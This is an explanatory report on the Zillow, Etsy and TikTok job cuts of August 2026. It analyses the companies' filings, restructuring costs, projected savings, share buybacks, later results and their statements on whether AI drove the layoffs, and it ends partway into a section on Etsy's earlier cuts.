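# Zillow, Etsy and TikTok job cuts in summer 2026

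## What happened in August 2026?

In the first week of August 2026, three internet companies announced layoffs within two days. The property site Zillow cut just over 500 jobs, the craft marketplace Etsy cut about 220, and the video app TikTok said it would close an office of 250 people in Nashville, Tennessee. For five months up to July, US employers had cited artificial intelligence (AI) more often than any other reason for job cuts, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas figures in Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (2026). Reporters therefore asked Zillow and TikTok whether AI had played a part. Neither answered at the time. Etsy's chief executive said AI had not driven Etsy's cuts.

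Zillow announced its cuts first, on Tuesday 4 August. Its chief executive, Jeremy Wacksman, published a post on the company's site titled "How we're organizing for the path ahead", according to BAM's *Zillow Cuts 500+ Employees Ahead of Its Q2 Earnings Report* (2026). In the passages reprinted in Online Marketplaces' *Zillow Cuts 500 Jobs Ahead of Second Quarter Earnings* (2026), Wacksman wrote that changes to the organisation required "the elimination of some roles", and gave cost discipline and efficiency as the reasons. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, put the cut at about 7% of Zillow's worldwide staff. Zillow did not say which teams would lose people, but 91 of the jobs were in Washington State, where it has its headquarters, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Zillow layoffs to affect 'just over' 500 employees; 91 in WA*. The next day Zillow reported second-quarter revenue of $772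 million, up 18% on a year earlier, according to Real Estate News' *Zillow beats Q2 forecasts with 18% spike in revenue* (2026).

Etsy announced its job cuts on Wednesday 5 August, two days after a committee of its board approved the plan. Etsy's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, put the cuts at about 220 jobs, or 12% of the workforce, leaving roughly 1,600 people. Etsy also disclosed in the filing that its board had authorised it to buy back up to another $2 billion of its own shares. The chief executive, Kruti Patel Goyal, told employees by email that the layoffs would mostly affect product and engineering staff, McLymore reported for Reuters in *Etsy lays off 12% of workforce as part of restructuring plan*.

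On the same Wednesday, TikTok's US operator notified Tennessee's labour department that it would permanently close its Nashville office on 5 October. Asher (2026), a state official, put the number of affected workers at 250 in *Employee Dislocation Notification*. Staff learned of the closure that morning, when TikTok logged them out of their laptops and told them they would receive severance, according to The Next Web's *TikTok is cutting 250 jobs, including moderators*.

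Besides cutting jobs in Nashville, TikTok began offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin that month. Unions and newspapers had known since July that jobs there were at risk.

 

The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026) reported on 17 August that TikTok would create 320 new posts in Dublin but still end up with about 300 fewer workers. Outlook Business, citing the Irish Independent, reported that 667 Dublin roles were under threat. On 18 August TikTok filed a notice in Washington State for 75 more layoffs in Bellevue, near Seattle. *TikTok cuts 75 jobs in Seattle area, hitting e-commerce teams* (Bishop, 2026) reported that almost all were in its shopping business. TikTok disclosed these cuts by location, so any total for the company depends on which offices one counts.

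*Tech Layoffs in 2026 Already Beat Last Year's Total* (2026), by Clarizza Potoy in IBTimes UK on Saturday 8 August, listed Zillow, TikTok, Etsy and Google as the latest companies to cut jobs. It reported that Layoffs.fyi, a public tracker that adds up tech layoffs from press reports and company statements, had counted 125,759 people laid off in 2026 by 6 August, against 122,606 in all of 2025. The TikTok cut in the story is almost certainly the Nashville closure, since the same outlet had covered it a day earlier in *TikTok Lays Off 250 Employees* (2026) and the Bellevue notice did not yet exist.

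Potoy wrote that fewer companies had announced cuts than in the same period of 2025, but the 2025 figure she gave, 278 companies, covers the whole year. The companies in the story appeared together because they had all announced cuts in the same week, though their businesses have little in common.

### How the three companies earn their money

Zillow runs the best-known US site for looking up homes to buy or rent, and also owns Trulia and StreetEasy. It makes most of its money by connecting home shoppers with partner estate agents and its own mortgage business (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow CEO's reality check on AI agents*). Its other large source of revenue is rentals, where landlords pay to advertise. In the second quarter of 2026, the for-sale business brought in $549 million and rentals $209 million, out of total revenue of $772 million.

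Etsy, based in Brooklyn, runs an online marketplace where small sellers offer mostly handmade and vintage goods. Investors watch both its gross merchandise sales, which are the total value of everything sold through the marketplace, and its revenue, which comes from the fees and advertising that sellers pay for. Second-quarter revenue was $668.3 million, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Etsy Cuts 12% of Workforce to Move Faster*.

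TikTok earns its money from advertisers and from TikTok Shop, which lets people buy products inside the app. A new American venture, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, has run the US app since January 2026 and is the employer that closed the Nashville office. Non-Chinese investors led by Oracle, Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX own about 80% of the venture, and TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, kept 19.9%, The Next Web reported.

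### The terms in the announcements

In a layoff, an employer ends a job because it is removing the role, not because of the worker's conduct. Zillow removed roles in August. It had also cut about 200 people in January, but it described those cuts as performance-related and part of its annual review. Dismissing someone for poor performance leaves the role open, so the employer can hire a replacement.

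Zillow had 7,058 employees on 31 March, only ten fewer than at the end of 2025, and GeekWire concluded that the company had largely refilled the posts it cut in January. Cutting 500 jobs from that workforce is a reduction of about 7%. Etsy's 220 job cuts are a larger share of its workforce, 12% of roughly 1,820 people.

A restructuring charge is the one-time cost that a company books for a reorganisation, mostly severance and benefits. Etsy expects to book about $35 million by the end of September, or around $159,000 for each job removed. Some companies combine these charges with impairments, which are write-downs of assets such as office leases they no longer need. Zillow's second-quarter accounts include $36 million of restructuring and impairment costs, according to The Close's *Zillow Cuts More Than 500 Jobs as Q2 Revenue Rises 18%* (2026). That quarter ended on 30 June, five weeks before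 Wacksman's post, so the $36 million can't be treated as simply the severance bill for the 500 jobs.

Companies often ask investors to judge them by adjusted EBITDA, which is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (the gradual writing-off of assets), with certain other items also left out. Suppose a company takes in $100 million and spends $70 million on wages and other running costs. It also records $10 million of depreciation, a $5 million restructuring charge, and $5 million of interest and tax. Its net profit is $10 million, but its adjusted EBITDA is $30 million. Companies differ in what they leave out. Etsy (2025) listed pay in shares, currency losses and "other non-recurring expenses" among its exclusions. After layoffs, adjusted EBITDA includes the savings on wages but not the severance.

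Annualised savings are what a company would save over twelve months at its new, lower rate of spending. If a company cuts 100 jobs costing $200,000 a year each, with the last pay day on 30 September, it saves $5 million in that calendar year but can truthfully announce annualised savings of $20 million.

Many of the firm facts about these cuts come from Form 8-K reports and WARN notices. A company with shares on a US exchange files a Form 8-K with the securities regulator soon after a major event. Etsy's gives the size of the cut, the expected charge and the timetable, and Etsy attached part of Patel Goyal's message to staff. TikTok's US operator has no listed shares and files no such reports, so the public record of its layoffs is the WARN notice, the advance warning that federal law and some state laws require from employers before a large layoff or closure.

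TikTok's WARN notice for Bellevue lists job titles, but its Nashville notice did not specify the roles, according to *TikTok to close Nashville office, lay off 250 employees* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026). Nashville council member Terry Vo and press reports identified some of the Nashville workers as content moderators, who screen uploads for violent or explicit material.

### The three cuts side by side

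Trackers and researchers call a job cut AI-attributed when the employer names AI as a reason for it. None of the three announcements meets that definition, though only Etsy denied that AI was the cause. The Next Web's *Zillow calls itself “AI-native”* reported that two news sites asked Zillow whether AI was the cause and that neither got an answer. The table covers cuts from the first week of August, which for TikTok includes only those in Nashville. Calculating a percentage for TikTok would require a current headcount. MPR News' *TikTok cuts jobs as tech layoffs continue to mount* (2024) put its US staff at about 7,000, but that was two years before the change of ownership.

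| | Zillow | Etsy | TikTok (Nashville) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date announced | 4 August 2026 | 5 August 2026 | 5 August 2026 |
| Jobs cut | Just over 500 | About 220 | 250 |
| Share of staff | About 7% | About 12% | **Not disclosed** (the whole Nashville office) |
| Jobs named by the company | **Not disclosed** | Mostly product and engineering | **Not disclosed** (press reports: some content moderators) |
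| Reason given | Cost discipline and efficiency | Simpler structure, faster decisions | To "streamline our operations" and align teams |
| What the company said of AI | **Not disclosed** (no answer to reporters when it announced the cuts) | The cuts "weren't driven by AI", but AI is changing the skills Etsy needs | **Not disclosed** (no answer to reporters) |

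## Why did Zillow cut more than 500 jobs while its revenue was growing?

Zillow said it cut the jobs to control costs, and most of its figures fit that explanation. Revenue rose 18% in the second quarter of 2026, but running costs rose slightly faster, and Zillow expected its growth to slow in the second half of the year. But it had $682 million in cash and investments at the end of June, and had spent more than that buying back its own shares since January, so it was not short of money.

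In his 4 August post, Wacksman presented the layoffs as necessary for further growth. He wanted to "ensure we are organized to continue winning into the future", he wrote, as quoted in Real Estate News' *Zillow cuts 500+ roles ahead of Q2 earnings release* (2026). He wrote that growing at scale would require Zillow "to work differently than we do today". The next day he told Real Estate News that the layoffs were the result of a "structural reorganization". The property news site Storeys noted that he did not say in the post whether more changes would follow.

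### Which jobs Zillow cut

The best evidence about which jobs Zillow cut is the notice it filed with Washington State's employment department. GeekWire reviewed the 91 positions in the notice and found that most were senior. Five were directors, three were senior directors and 14 were at principal level, a rank that tech companies give to their most experienced specialists. The most common title was senior product manager, which accounted for seven jobs. Zillow also cut four senior software engineers, four software engineers one rank below, and four senior researchers who study how people use its products. Product and engineering jobs made up more than a third of the list.

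Some of the people on the list worked on AI, including a senior machine learning engineer, a senior manager of machine learning engineering and a senior applied scientist. Zillow also cut an annotation lead, a job associated with labelling data to train AI models.

These 91 jobs are 18% of the total and may not be typical. Zillow has let its staff work remotely since 2020, so the other 400 or so people could have been almost anywhere. Companies tend to keep senior people near headquarters, so the Washington list may overstate how senior the whole group was. Zillow also said in the notice that some of the terminations involved relocating or contracting out work.

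Senior staff are expensive, so one would expect a list like this from a company trying to lower its costs. The list would also fit Wacksman's other stated aim, to move faster, if Zillow was removing layers of management. The job titles alone don't show which aim mattered more.

### What the layoffs cost and what they save

On an investor call on 5 August, Zillow's finance chief, Jeremy Hofmann, said the company had recorded $36 million of restructuring costs in the second quarter and expected another $23 million to $28 million in the third (Zillow Group, 2026). The costs would total $59 million to $64 million, or about $118,000 to $128,000 for each of 500 jobs.

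Hofmann estimated that the cuts would save about $75 million a year compared with the second-quarter rate of spending, or $150,000 a job. The true saving is probably larger, because Zillow based the estimate on adjusted EBITDA, a profit measure that excludes pay in shares. At $75 million a year, Zillow would recoup the restructuring costs in nine to ten months. Staff in Washington stayed on the payroll until 5 October, so if the rest left at about the same time, Zillow would recoup those costs in the summer of 2027.

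He also gave a larger figure, $140 million a year, which included "reductions from previously planned headcount growth". The extra $65 million comes from jobs that Zillow had planned to create and now would not, so it does not reduce the current wage bill. Hofmann did not say how many hires Zillow had cancelled, but at $150,000 each, $65 million would pay for about 430 people. By that estimate, Zillow cut almost as many planned jobs as existing ones. Counting both kinds of saving, it would recoup its costs in just over five months.

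The $36 million may include impairments as well as severance, in which case laid-off workers received less than $118,000 on average.

Zillow booked the charge before telling staff about the layoffs. Under US accounting rules, a company can book severance before announcing layoffs if the payments are probable and it can estimate them. If most of the $36 million was severance, Zillow's managers had probably settled on the layoffs by the end of June.

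### Costs were growing faster than revenue

Zillow's running costs grew slightly faster than its revenue between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Revenue in the 2025 quarter was about $654 million, judging by the 18% growth Zillow reported a year later. Adjusted EBITDA was $155 million, according to Real Estate News, which leaves running costs of about $500 million. A year later, revenue was up roughly $118 million, while costs were up $97 million, or about 19%, to $596 million. Adjusted EBITDA rose to $176 million but slipped from nearly 24% of revenue to 23%.

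GeekWire had also reported, before the results came out, that Zillow's spending was growing nearly as fast as its revenue. The money was going to rental listings, loan officers, advertising and legal bills. Executives had told investors in May that spending would ease in the second half of the year, and the August layoffs were one way to reduce it.

Some of the new revenue was expensive to earn. Rentals revenue grew 31% and mortgage revenue grew 75%, and together they accounted for nearly three-quarters of the increase. A mortgage business needs more loan officers as it makes more loans. Residential revenue, which comes mostly from estate agents and is still the largest part of Zillow's revenue, grew only 7%.

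Zillow's net profit was also small. Real Estate News (2026) reported a profit of $23 million for all of 2025, after a loss of $112 million in 2024. Zillow earned $46 million in the first quarter of 2026 and lost $4 million in the second. Without the $36 million restructuring charge, and ignoring tax, it would have made about $32 million in the second quarter.

The housing market was getting worse as well. Zillow had planned for the number and size of new home-purchase mortgages to hold steady in 2026. By August it expected a decline in the second half, because interest rates had risen since early March. When it cut the jobs, it was already telling investors to expect revenue growth of about 11% in the third quarter, down from 18%, and no growth in residential revenue.

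Other property companies had also cut jobs. GeekWire reported that CoStar had reduced the inside-sales team at its Homes.com site by nearly 40% in recent months. Rocket Companies cut about 2% of its combined workforce weeks after it bought Zillow's rival Redfin in July 2025.

### Zillow was changing how it charges agents

Zillow's forecast was also lower because the company was changing how it earns money from home sales. Under its older model, estate agents paid Zillow to connect them with home shoppers, and lenders paid to advertise alongside the agents. Zillow booked the revenue as soon as it made the connection. Under the newer model, Zillow Preferred, an agent pays only when a sale closes. Zillow also tries to sell the buyer a mortgage through its own lender, Zillow Home Loans.

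The newer model brings in more money per shopper, but later. Hofmann said Zillow usually earns its mortgage revenue six to twelve months after connecting a shopper with an agent.

Zillow was moving to the new model quickly. Preferred agents handled 21% of connections at the end of 2024, 44% at the end of 2025 and 61% by the second quarter of 2026. Zillow planned to pass 75% by the end of the year. Hofmann expected the delay in mortgage revenue to reduce for-sale revenue growth by two to three percentage points in the third quarter. He expected the delay and the seasonal dip in home shopping together to reduce it by four to six points in the fourth quarter.

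Brad Erickson, an analyst at RBC Capital Markets, asked whether the change would reduce profits. He pointed out that lenders used to pay Zillow just for the introduction, but Zillow now seemed to need its own mortgage business to close the loan. Hofmann acknowledged that building up Zillow Home Loans had reduced margins in the past, but said that its loans now made money. He also said that in 2025 the new model had brought in 23% more revenue per connection than the old one, and that he expected the advantage to reach 35% by the end of 2026.

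Hofmann linked the layoffs to this strategy only loosely, saying that Zillow had cut the jobs "as we continue to scale our integrated strategy and drive efficiencies". The change gave Zillow a reason to save on wages, because it had to pay its staff every month while more of its income arrived up to a year later, but Hofmann did not say that it needed to do so.

### The share price, buybacks and legal bills

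Investors had reason to press Zillow for higher profits. Its shares had lost about 47% of their value in a year, and they fell another 7.5% in after-hours trading on 5 August, even though revenue beat the $758 million analysts had expected. Zillow also wants adjusted EBITDA to reach 45% of revenue once the housing market is back to normal, almost double the 23% of the second quarter. Saving $75 million a year would raise that margin by about two and a half percentage points.

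The buybacks are harder to reconcile with an emphasis on cutting costs. Zillow spent $826 million on its own shares in the first half of 2026, about 11 times the annual savings it expects from laying off 500 people and enough to keep them employed for years. It generated $223 million of free cash flow in those six months, by its own adjusted measure, so it paid for most of the buybacks with money it already had. It was also authorized to buy another $1.1 billion of shares.

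Zillow can stop buying back shares whenever it likes, but wages recur every year. Buybacks don't count as an expense, so they don't affect adjusted EBITDA, but they do raise earnings per share. Zillow had 240 million shares at the start of the year and 225 million at the end of June, so the same total profit would come to nearly 7% more per share. Both the layoffs and the buybacks improved figures that investors watch. They suggest that Zillow was trying to become more profitable, not to survive.

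Legal bills put less pressure on Zillow in August than the headlines might suggest. Zillow was due in court that month against the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, over a $100 million deal with Redfin. The FTC complained that Redfin had agreed to shut down its own online apartment listings and use Zillow's, Fortune (2026) reported. The case cost Zillow $10 million in the second quarter, which the company excluded from adjusted EBITDA. In late August, Zillow settled with the FTC and five states that had also sued. The FTC said the settlement would unwind the deal.

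### An analyst asked "why now"

On the August call, Ryan McKeveny, an analyst at the research firm Zelman, asked Hofmann which jobs Zillow was cutting and why it was cutting them when rentals were growing strongly and the strategy seemed to be working.

Hofmann agreed that the strategy was working and said the layoffs would not affect the businesses Zillow was counting on for growth. He said Zillow had cut the jobs because "we saw opportunities to move faster" and to keep costs under control. He also wanted the organisation to be leaner. He did not say which jobs had gone, and his reasons did little to explain why Zillow made the cuts that quarter.

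Zillow's forecasts better explain the timing. Its managers had promised in May that spending would ease, they now expected a weaker mortgage market, and they had decided to speed up a change that would delay revenue. They forecast running costs of $560 million to $565 million for the third quarter, at least $31 million less than in the second. The layoffs could account for only part of that drop, since even a full quarter without the 500 salaries would save about $19 million.

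On the day of the call, Zillow also made Hofmann, the finance chief who presented the savings, its chief operating officer. Hofmann kept the finance job and replaced Jun Choo, who stepped down to focus on his health. Wacksman told McKeveny that the appointment did not mean a change of strategy.

### What Zillow said about AI

Zillow told GeekWire that AI did not drive the layoffs, a denial Etsy also made, but other reporters who asked Zillow got no reply. GeekWire first reported on 4 August that the company had not said whether AI was a factor. Its later story on the Washington notice reported that Zillow had denied it that same day. GeekWire only paraphrased the denial. In the words it quoted, a spokesperson spoke of having "the right people in the right roles" and did not mention AI.

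Some headlines had already connected the layoffs to AI. On the day of the announcement, the Seattle television station KIRO 7 published *Zillow slashes 500+ jobs as company leans harder into AI* (2026), mentioning both in the headline without quite stating that one had caused the other.

Zillow had encouraged people to associate the layoffs with AI by talking about it so much. In March, Zillow (2026) promoted an interview in which Wacksman described how AI was making the business more efficient. In April he told property executives that Zillow was retraining its employees to use AI and that the gains "are small, but they're compounding". On the August call, the day after the layoffs, he described the company as "AI native".

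On the same call, Nicholas Jones, an analyst at BNP Paribas, asked how Zillow was balancing the speed of its product development against the cost of running AI models. Wacksman replied that its teams were adding 30% to 40% more code to the company's software, with no loss of quality. The amount of code is a poor measure of useful work, since a good engineer may solve a problem by deleting some. But if engineers really can produce that much more, a company can choose between building more and employing fewer of them.

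Wacksman said Zillow was building more. He pointed to new features, including AI Mode, which lets people search for homes by describing what they want. About 20% of signed-in users had it at the time. In the same answer, he brought up the layoffs himself. He said the restructuring was "about cost management" and being leaner, and would get Zillow "to the future faster". He did not say that AI tools had replaced anyone. But he went directly from talking about faster engineers to talking about a smaller company, and more than a third of the jobs on the Washington list were in product and engineering.

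AI is an expense for Zillow as well. Hofmann told Jones that the company controlled the cost of AI Mode by sending each question to a suitable model instead of always using the most expensive one. He also said AI had helped Zillow Home Loans process mortgages more efficiently. He did not suggest that Zillow had cut wages to pay for AI.

Investors might also worry that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, will draw home shoppers away from Zillow's site. Wacksman rejected that idea in November. He thought most people would not want an agent to do their house hunting, even if they let one cancel their subscriptions, Bishop reported.

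### How the layoffs compare with earlier cuts

*Zillow announces second major round of layoffs this year* (McNamara, 2026) also counts the 200 people who lost their jobs in January for performance reasons as a round of layoffs. Zillow refilled most of those posts, so the company stayed almost the same size. The August cuts would leave it with about 6,550 people, before any other departures or new hires.

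Zillow made a much deeper cut in 2021, when it laid off a quarter of its staff after closing Zillow Offers, a business that bought homes from their owners and tried to resell them at a profit. The reason for those layoffs was clear, because Zillow no longer needed the people who ran that business. In August 2026, it did not announce the closure of any business. Hofmann said Zillow's plans for growth would continue with fewer people, which is harder for an outsider to check.

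Zillow Offers was still costing the company money five years later. Bishop (2026), in *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*, reported on 28 October that Zillow had settled a class action by shareholders who accused it of misleading them about the business. The US Supreme Court had declined three weeks earlier to hear Zillow's challenge to the case's class status. Zillow is to pay the settlement in cash, but it still needed a court's approval, according to Stempel (2026), in *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*. The $212.5 million equals nearly three years of the savings from laying off 500 people.

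### Results since the layoffs

In its next results, on 4 November, Zillow reported revenue of $724 million, up 7% on a year earlier, according to Sanders (2026) in *Zillow Group Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*. That was $21 million below the bottom of the range it had forecast in August. Mortgage rates had risen by almost one percentage point between the start of the quarter and early October, to about 7.5%, and residential revenue fell 4%.

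| | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026, forecast in August | Q3 2026, actual | Q4 2026, forecast in November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $772 million | $745–760 million | $724 million | $635–665 million |
| Growth on a year earlier | 18% | About 11% | 7% | About zero |
| Running costs | $596 million | $560–565 million | $542 million | About $530–535 million (revenue minus adjusted EBITDA) |
| Adjusted EBITDA | $176 million | $180–200 million | $182 million | $100–135 million |
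| Net loss | $4 million | No forecast given | $158 million | No forecast given |

Zillow just met its forecast of $180 million in adjusted EBITDA because it spent less than expected. It had expected to spend at least $560 million but spent $542 million. With revenue of $724 million, the expected spending would have left adjusted EBITDA of no more than $164 million.

Hofmann attributed the savings to the restructuring and cost management, but the layoffs can explain only a small part of them. Running costs fell by $54 million from the second quarter to the third. Even if all 500 people had left the payroll on 4 August, Zillow would have saved only about $12 million in wages by the end of September. Zillow made its cost forecast the day after the layoffs, so the forecast presumably already included them. The rest of the savings must have come from spending less on other things, perhaps advertising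 or making loans.

The settlement over Zillow Offers probably accounts for most of the $158 million net loss, since companies normally record such a cost in the quarter whose accounts they are still preparing when they settle. Zillow had also expected to record the remaining $23 million to $28 million of restructuring costs in that quarter. Its adjusted net income, which leaves out many unusual costs, was $124 million.

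Zillow forecast no revenue growth for the fourth quarter because it now expected new home-purchase mortgages to fall by 10% to 15%. It also lowered its full-year adjusted EBITDA forecast from $730–760 million to $655–690 million. The midpoint fell by about $73 million, almost as much as Zillow expected to save in a full year by cutting the jobs.

Zillow's managers said they were planning for a difficult market into 2027. Two weeks later, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies warned that the share price could come under pressure in the short term, according to Proactive's *Zillow faces fourth-quarter housing slowdown* (2026). Zillow's forecasts imply that running costs will fall by another $7 million to $12 million in the fourth quarter. The August layoffs alone could save that much, so the forecast does not depend on further layoffs.

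## Why did Etsy cut 12% of its staff and say it was not to save money?

A day after Zillow gave cost control as a reason for its layoffs, Etsy said that saving money was not the reason for its own. Its chief executive, Kruti Patel Goyal, told staff that the company needed a simpler structure to make decisions faster. Etsy was growing, its main business was profitable and it had just sold a subsidiary for about $1.4 billion, so it could afford to keep the 220 people it laid off. But it also expected the layoffs to lower its costs, and it included those savings in the higher profit forecast it gave investors the same day.

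### What Etsy planned

The board's audit committee approved the layoffs on 3 August, using authority delegated by the full board, according to Etsy's *Form 8-K* (2026). Etsy expected to finish laying off the 220 people, mostly product and engineering staff, by the end of September. Most of the $35 million in charges would be in cash.

According to the filing, Etsy cut the jobs to align better with its long-term priorities, partly by "simplifying Etsy's structure to improve coordination and speed of decision-making". The filing did not mention lower costs as an aim.

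Patel Goyal explained the decision more fully in her message to employees, but the part Etsy published may leave out some of her reasons.

### Patel Goyal's case for the layoffs

Patel Goyal wrote that her first priority had been "to get the business growing again", as quoted by Morton in *Etsy Lays Off 220 Employees, Cutting 12% Of Workforce In Restructuring*. Now that it was growing, she wanted to build an organisation that could take it further.

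Patel Goyal expected staff to ask why Etsy was laying people off when results were improving, and she answered in a section headed "Why now", which Steiner (2026) quoted at length in *Etsy Announces Layoffs after $1.4 Billion Infusion in Cash*. She wrote that the decision was about where Etsy needed to go next, and that its progress allowed it to "act from a position of strength". Etsy was also about to plan for 2027, and she did not want teams to base their plans on an organisation that managers already knew they would change.

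She also wanted fewer silos, or teams that work in isolation, and fewer handoffs, where one team passes its finished part of a job to another. For example, if a change to the checkout page needs a designer, a payments engineer and a data specialist from three different teams, the work may have to wait until each team has time, and three managers may have to agree. A single team with all three skills could avoid much of that delay. Etsy also wanted teams to have fewer layers of management and a wider range of duties.

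She said the changes would save money, but that Etsy had not begun with "a cost reduction target or a goal of making Etsy smaller" and would keep hiring in areas that mattered to its strategy. She also said AI had not driven the decisions, although it was changing how people at Etsy worked. She wanted to "combine talented people with powerful new technology", without replacing one with the other.

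### Had growth returned?

Etsy's sales figures support the first step of the argument. Gross merchandise sales were $2.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 7.5% from a year earlier, and had grown for three quarters in a row. Revenue rose faster, to $668.3 million, because Etsy kept a larger share of each sale through fees and advertising.

The recovery began before Patel Goyal became chief executive in January. The first of the three straight quarters of growth was the last quarter of 2025, when Josh Silverman still ran the company. Patel Goyal was then its president and chief growth officer, so she could claim some of the credit. In October 2025, Etsy (2025) reported that combined sales on Etsy and Depop, its second-hand fashion app, were growing again.

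Etsy had been less successful at winning back buyers. It had about 93 million active buyers at its peak in 2023 and 86.5 million at the end of 2025, according to *Etsy's new CEO cracks down on AI listings* (Wahba, 2026). By June 2026 it had 87 million, 350,000 more than in March but 0.4% fewer than a year earlier. The average buyer was spending $124 a year, up 2.8%. Etsy was stronger than it had been for some time, and its sales were growing, but its customer base had barely begun to recover.

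Press reports gave different growth rates for Etsy's revenue. Retail TouchPoints reported 9.3%, Retail Dive reported just over 6%, and StockStory's *Etsy (NYSE:ETSY) Reports Strong Q2 CY2026* (2026) called revenue flat. All three used $668.3 million for 2026 but compared it with different figures for 2025, because Etsy had sold two businesses in the meantime.

Etsy sold Reverb, a marketplace for musical instruments, on 2 June 2025, so the second quarter of 2025 included two months of Reverb's revenue, which came to $17.6 million (Etsy, 2025). After agreeing to sell Depop in February 2026, Etsy removed Depop from its main revenue figures, including those for past periods, but it did not remove Reverb. Etsy (2026) warned investors that this made the totals hard to compare and gave separate growth rates for the Etsy marketplace alone.

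| Businesses included in the 2025 figure | Revenue, Q2 2025 | Change to $668.3 million in Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Etsy marketplace only | About $611 million | Up 9.3% |
| Etsy and Reverb | About $629 million | Up about 6% |
| Etsy, Reverb and Depop | $672.7 million | Down 0.7%, or "flat" |

The 9.3% figure best shows how the remaining business was doing, since it covers only the Etsy marketplace in both periods. The same problem affects gross merchandise sales. Reverb sold $153 million of goods in those two months of 2025, and including them in the 2025 total reduces Etsy's growth from 7.5% to about 1%.

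### Why a growing company reported a loss

Etsy reported a net loss of $46.7 million for the second quarter, but its continuing business made a profit of $114.3 million, according to The Next Web's *Etsy is cutting 12% of its staff*. The $161 million difference came from Depop.

Under US accounting rules, a company that is selling a major business must report that business on a separate line called discontinued operations. The line includes the business's profit or loss and any write-downs and taxes linked to the sale. Etsy completed the sale to eBay on 30 July, a month after the quarter ended, so the $1.4 billion did not appear in the second-quarter accounts.

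Etsy had paid about $1.6 billion for Depop in 2021. The loss in the accounts depends on how much Depop was still worth in Etsy's books, not on the $200 million gap between the two prices. That book value may have been quite different from what Etsy paid.

Reported earnings per share differed for the same reason. StockStory reported a profit of 98 cents a share, counting only the continuing business. AP's *Etsy* (2026) reported a loss of 36 cents and The Next Web a loss of 49 cents, both including Depop. The two loss figures probably differ because they are based on different share counts.

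Despite the loss, Etsy's operations were profitable after paying its staff. Operating profit for the quarter, which excludes Depop, interest and tax, was about $125 million, or 18.7% of revenue, up from 11.4% a year earlier. First-half operating profit was $245.1 million, according to Retail Insight Network (2026).

### Would a flatter Etsy be faster?

It is much harder to check whether Etsy's structure was slowing it down. Etsy did not publish figures on how many layers of management it had, how long projects took or how often work passed between teams, so outsiders have to rely on Patel Goyal's account. She was well placed to know, because she had worked there since 2011 and had overseen engineering and marketing.

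Cutting product and engineering jobs fits her explanation. Those teams build and change the website, so a company worried about slow development would look there first. But a company trying to save money might also choose them, because they tend to be well paid. The ranks of the people who left would be better evidence. If many were managers, Etsy was probably removing layers of management, but the Form 8-K gives no breakdown by rank.

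Cutting staff can also slow a company down, at least for a while. Those who remain have to take over unfamiliar work, and those who leave may be the only ones who understand some part of the system. Etsy listed "potential disruption to our business and operations" among the risks of the plan. Finishing the plan in September would limit most of the disruption to the months before the Christmas shopping season.

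Planning for 2027 plausibly explains the timing, because managers who draw up budgets in the autumn need to know who will be on their teams. It does not explain why the new organisation had to be 12% smaller, since Etsy could have merged teams and moved people between them without laying anyone off.

### Did Etsy want the savings?

Etsy told shareholders in a letter that the layoffs were "not a cost cutting move". In the same letter, as Morton reported, Etsy said the layoffs would lower operating costs in the near term. It had already included the savings in its raised full-year forecast, which put adjusted EBITDA at 29% to 30% of revenue.

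These statements can both be true, since a company can reorganise for speed and also welcome the savings. But the savings would not have raised Etsy's profit forecast if it had planned to reinvest them all immediately, so at least some of the money was going to improve its margin in 2026.

Neither the Form 8-K nor Morton's account of the letter gives a figure for the savings. If Etsy saves as much per job as Zillow expected to, about $150,000 a year, it would save $33 million a year in total. It would recover the $35 million in charges in just over a year, and a full year of savings would raise its adjusted EBITDA margin by a little over one percentage point. Savings in 2026 would be much smaller because many salaries would run until at least August or September. These estimates could easily be too low if Etsy's engineers cost more than the average person Zillow laid off.

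According to Morton, Etsy planned to keep investing in product, engineering, customer operations, machine learning, marketing, trust and international growth. Those areas cover most of what an online marketplace does, and Etsy did not say how much it would spend or how many jobs it would add in any of them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the savings it has reinvested.

Etsy's audit committee approved a $2 billion share buyback on the same day as the layoffs, which makes it hard to argue that the company needed the money. The buyback was equal to about a quarter of Etsy's market value at the time and about 60 times the estimated annual savings from the layoffs. Etsy had already spent about $250 million on its own shares in the second quarter, though it generated only about $158 million in free cash flow. It expected the money from Depop to help it buy more.

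Etsy can stop its buyback at any time, as Zillow can, and the money from Depop comes only once, but Etsy would have to pay the 220 salaries every year. Still, it had enough cash to keep the staff and invest in new projects, so something other than a shortage of cash must explain the cuts.

One possible explanation is the reason Patel Goyal gave. Another is that investors wanted more profit per dollar of revenue, whether or not Etsy was short of cash. Steiner pointed out that Marc Steinberg, a partner at Elliott Management, sat on Etsy's board. Elliott, which won the seat in 2024, is an activist investor, meaning it buys shares in companies and presses them to make changes. There is no public evidence that Elliott asked for these layoffs.

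The Next Web was more suspicious, calling talk of speed and focus "standard cover" for layoffs at profitable technology companies. It had no inside information about Etsy's decision. Its strongest evidence was that Etsy had beaten its revenue forecasts and announced a huge buyback on the day it cut the jobs. This shows that Etsy did not have to make the layoffs, but not why it chose to.

Investors barely reacted. Etsy's shares fell 0.7% on the day and another 1.6% in after-hours trading.

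### What Etsy said about AI

Etsy denied that AI had caused the layoffs, but it wanted more staff who could work with AI. Its finance chief, Lanny Baker, told investors that the company would build its expertise in product, engineering and customer operations. He singled out "expanding and strengthening our team's machine learning skills", The Next Web reported. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which software learns patterns from data, such as which items a shopper is likely to buy.

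Product and engineering were losing the most jobs, but they were also among the areas where Etsy planned to invest. An engineer could lose their job because Etsy wanted someone with different skills, even if no AI tool could do that engineer's work. That would be consistent with Patel Goyal's denial if she meant that Etsy was not replacing people with software. But AI would still be part of the reason Etsy wanted a different mix of staff.

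### The layoffs in 2023 and 2017

In December 2023, Etsy announced a cut of almost the same size, about 225 layoffs or 11% of its workforce, and said one aim was to lower operating costs.

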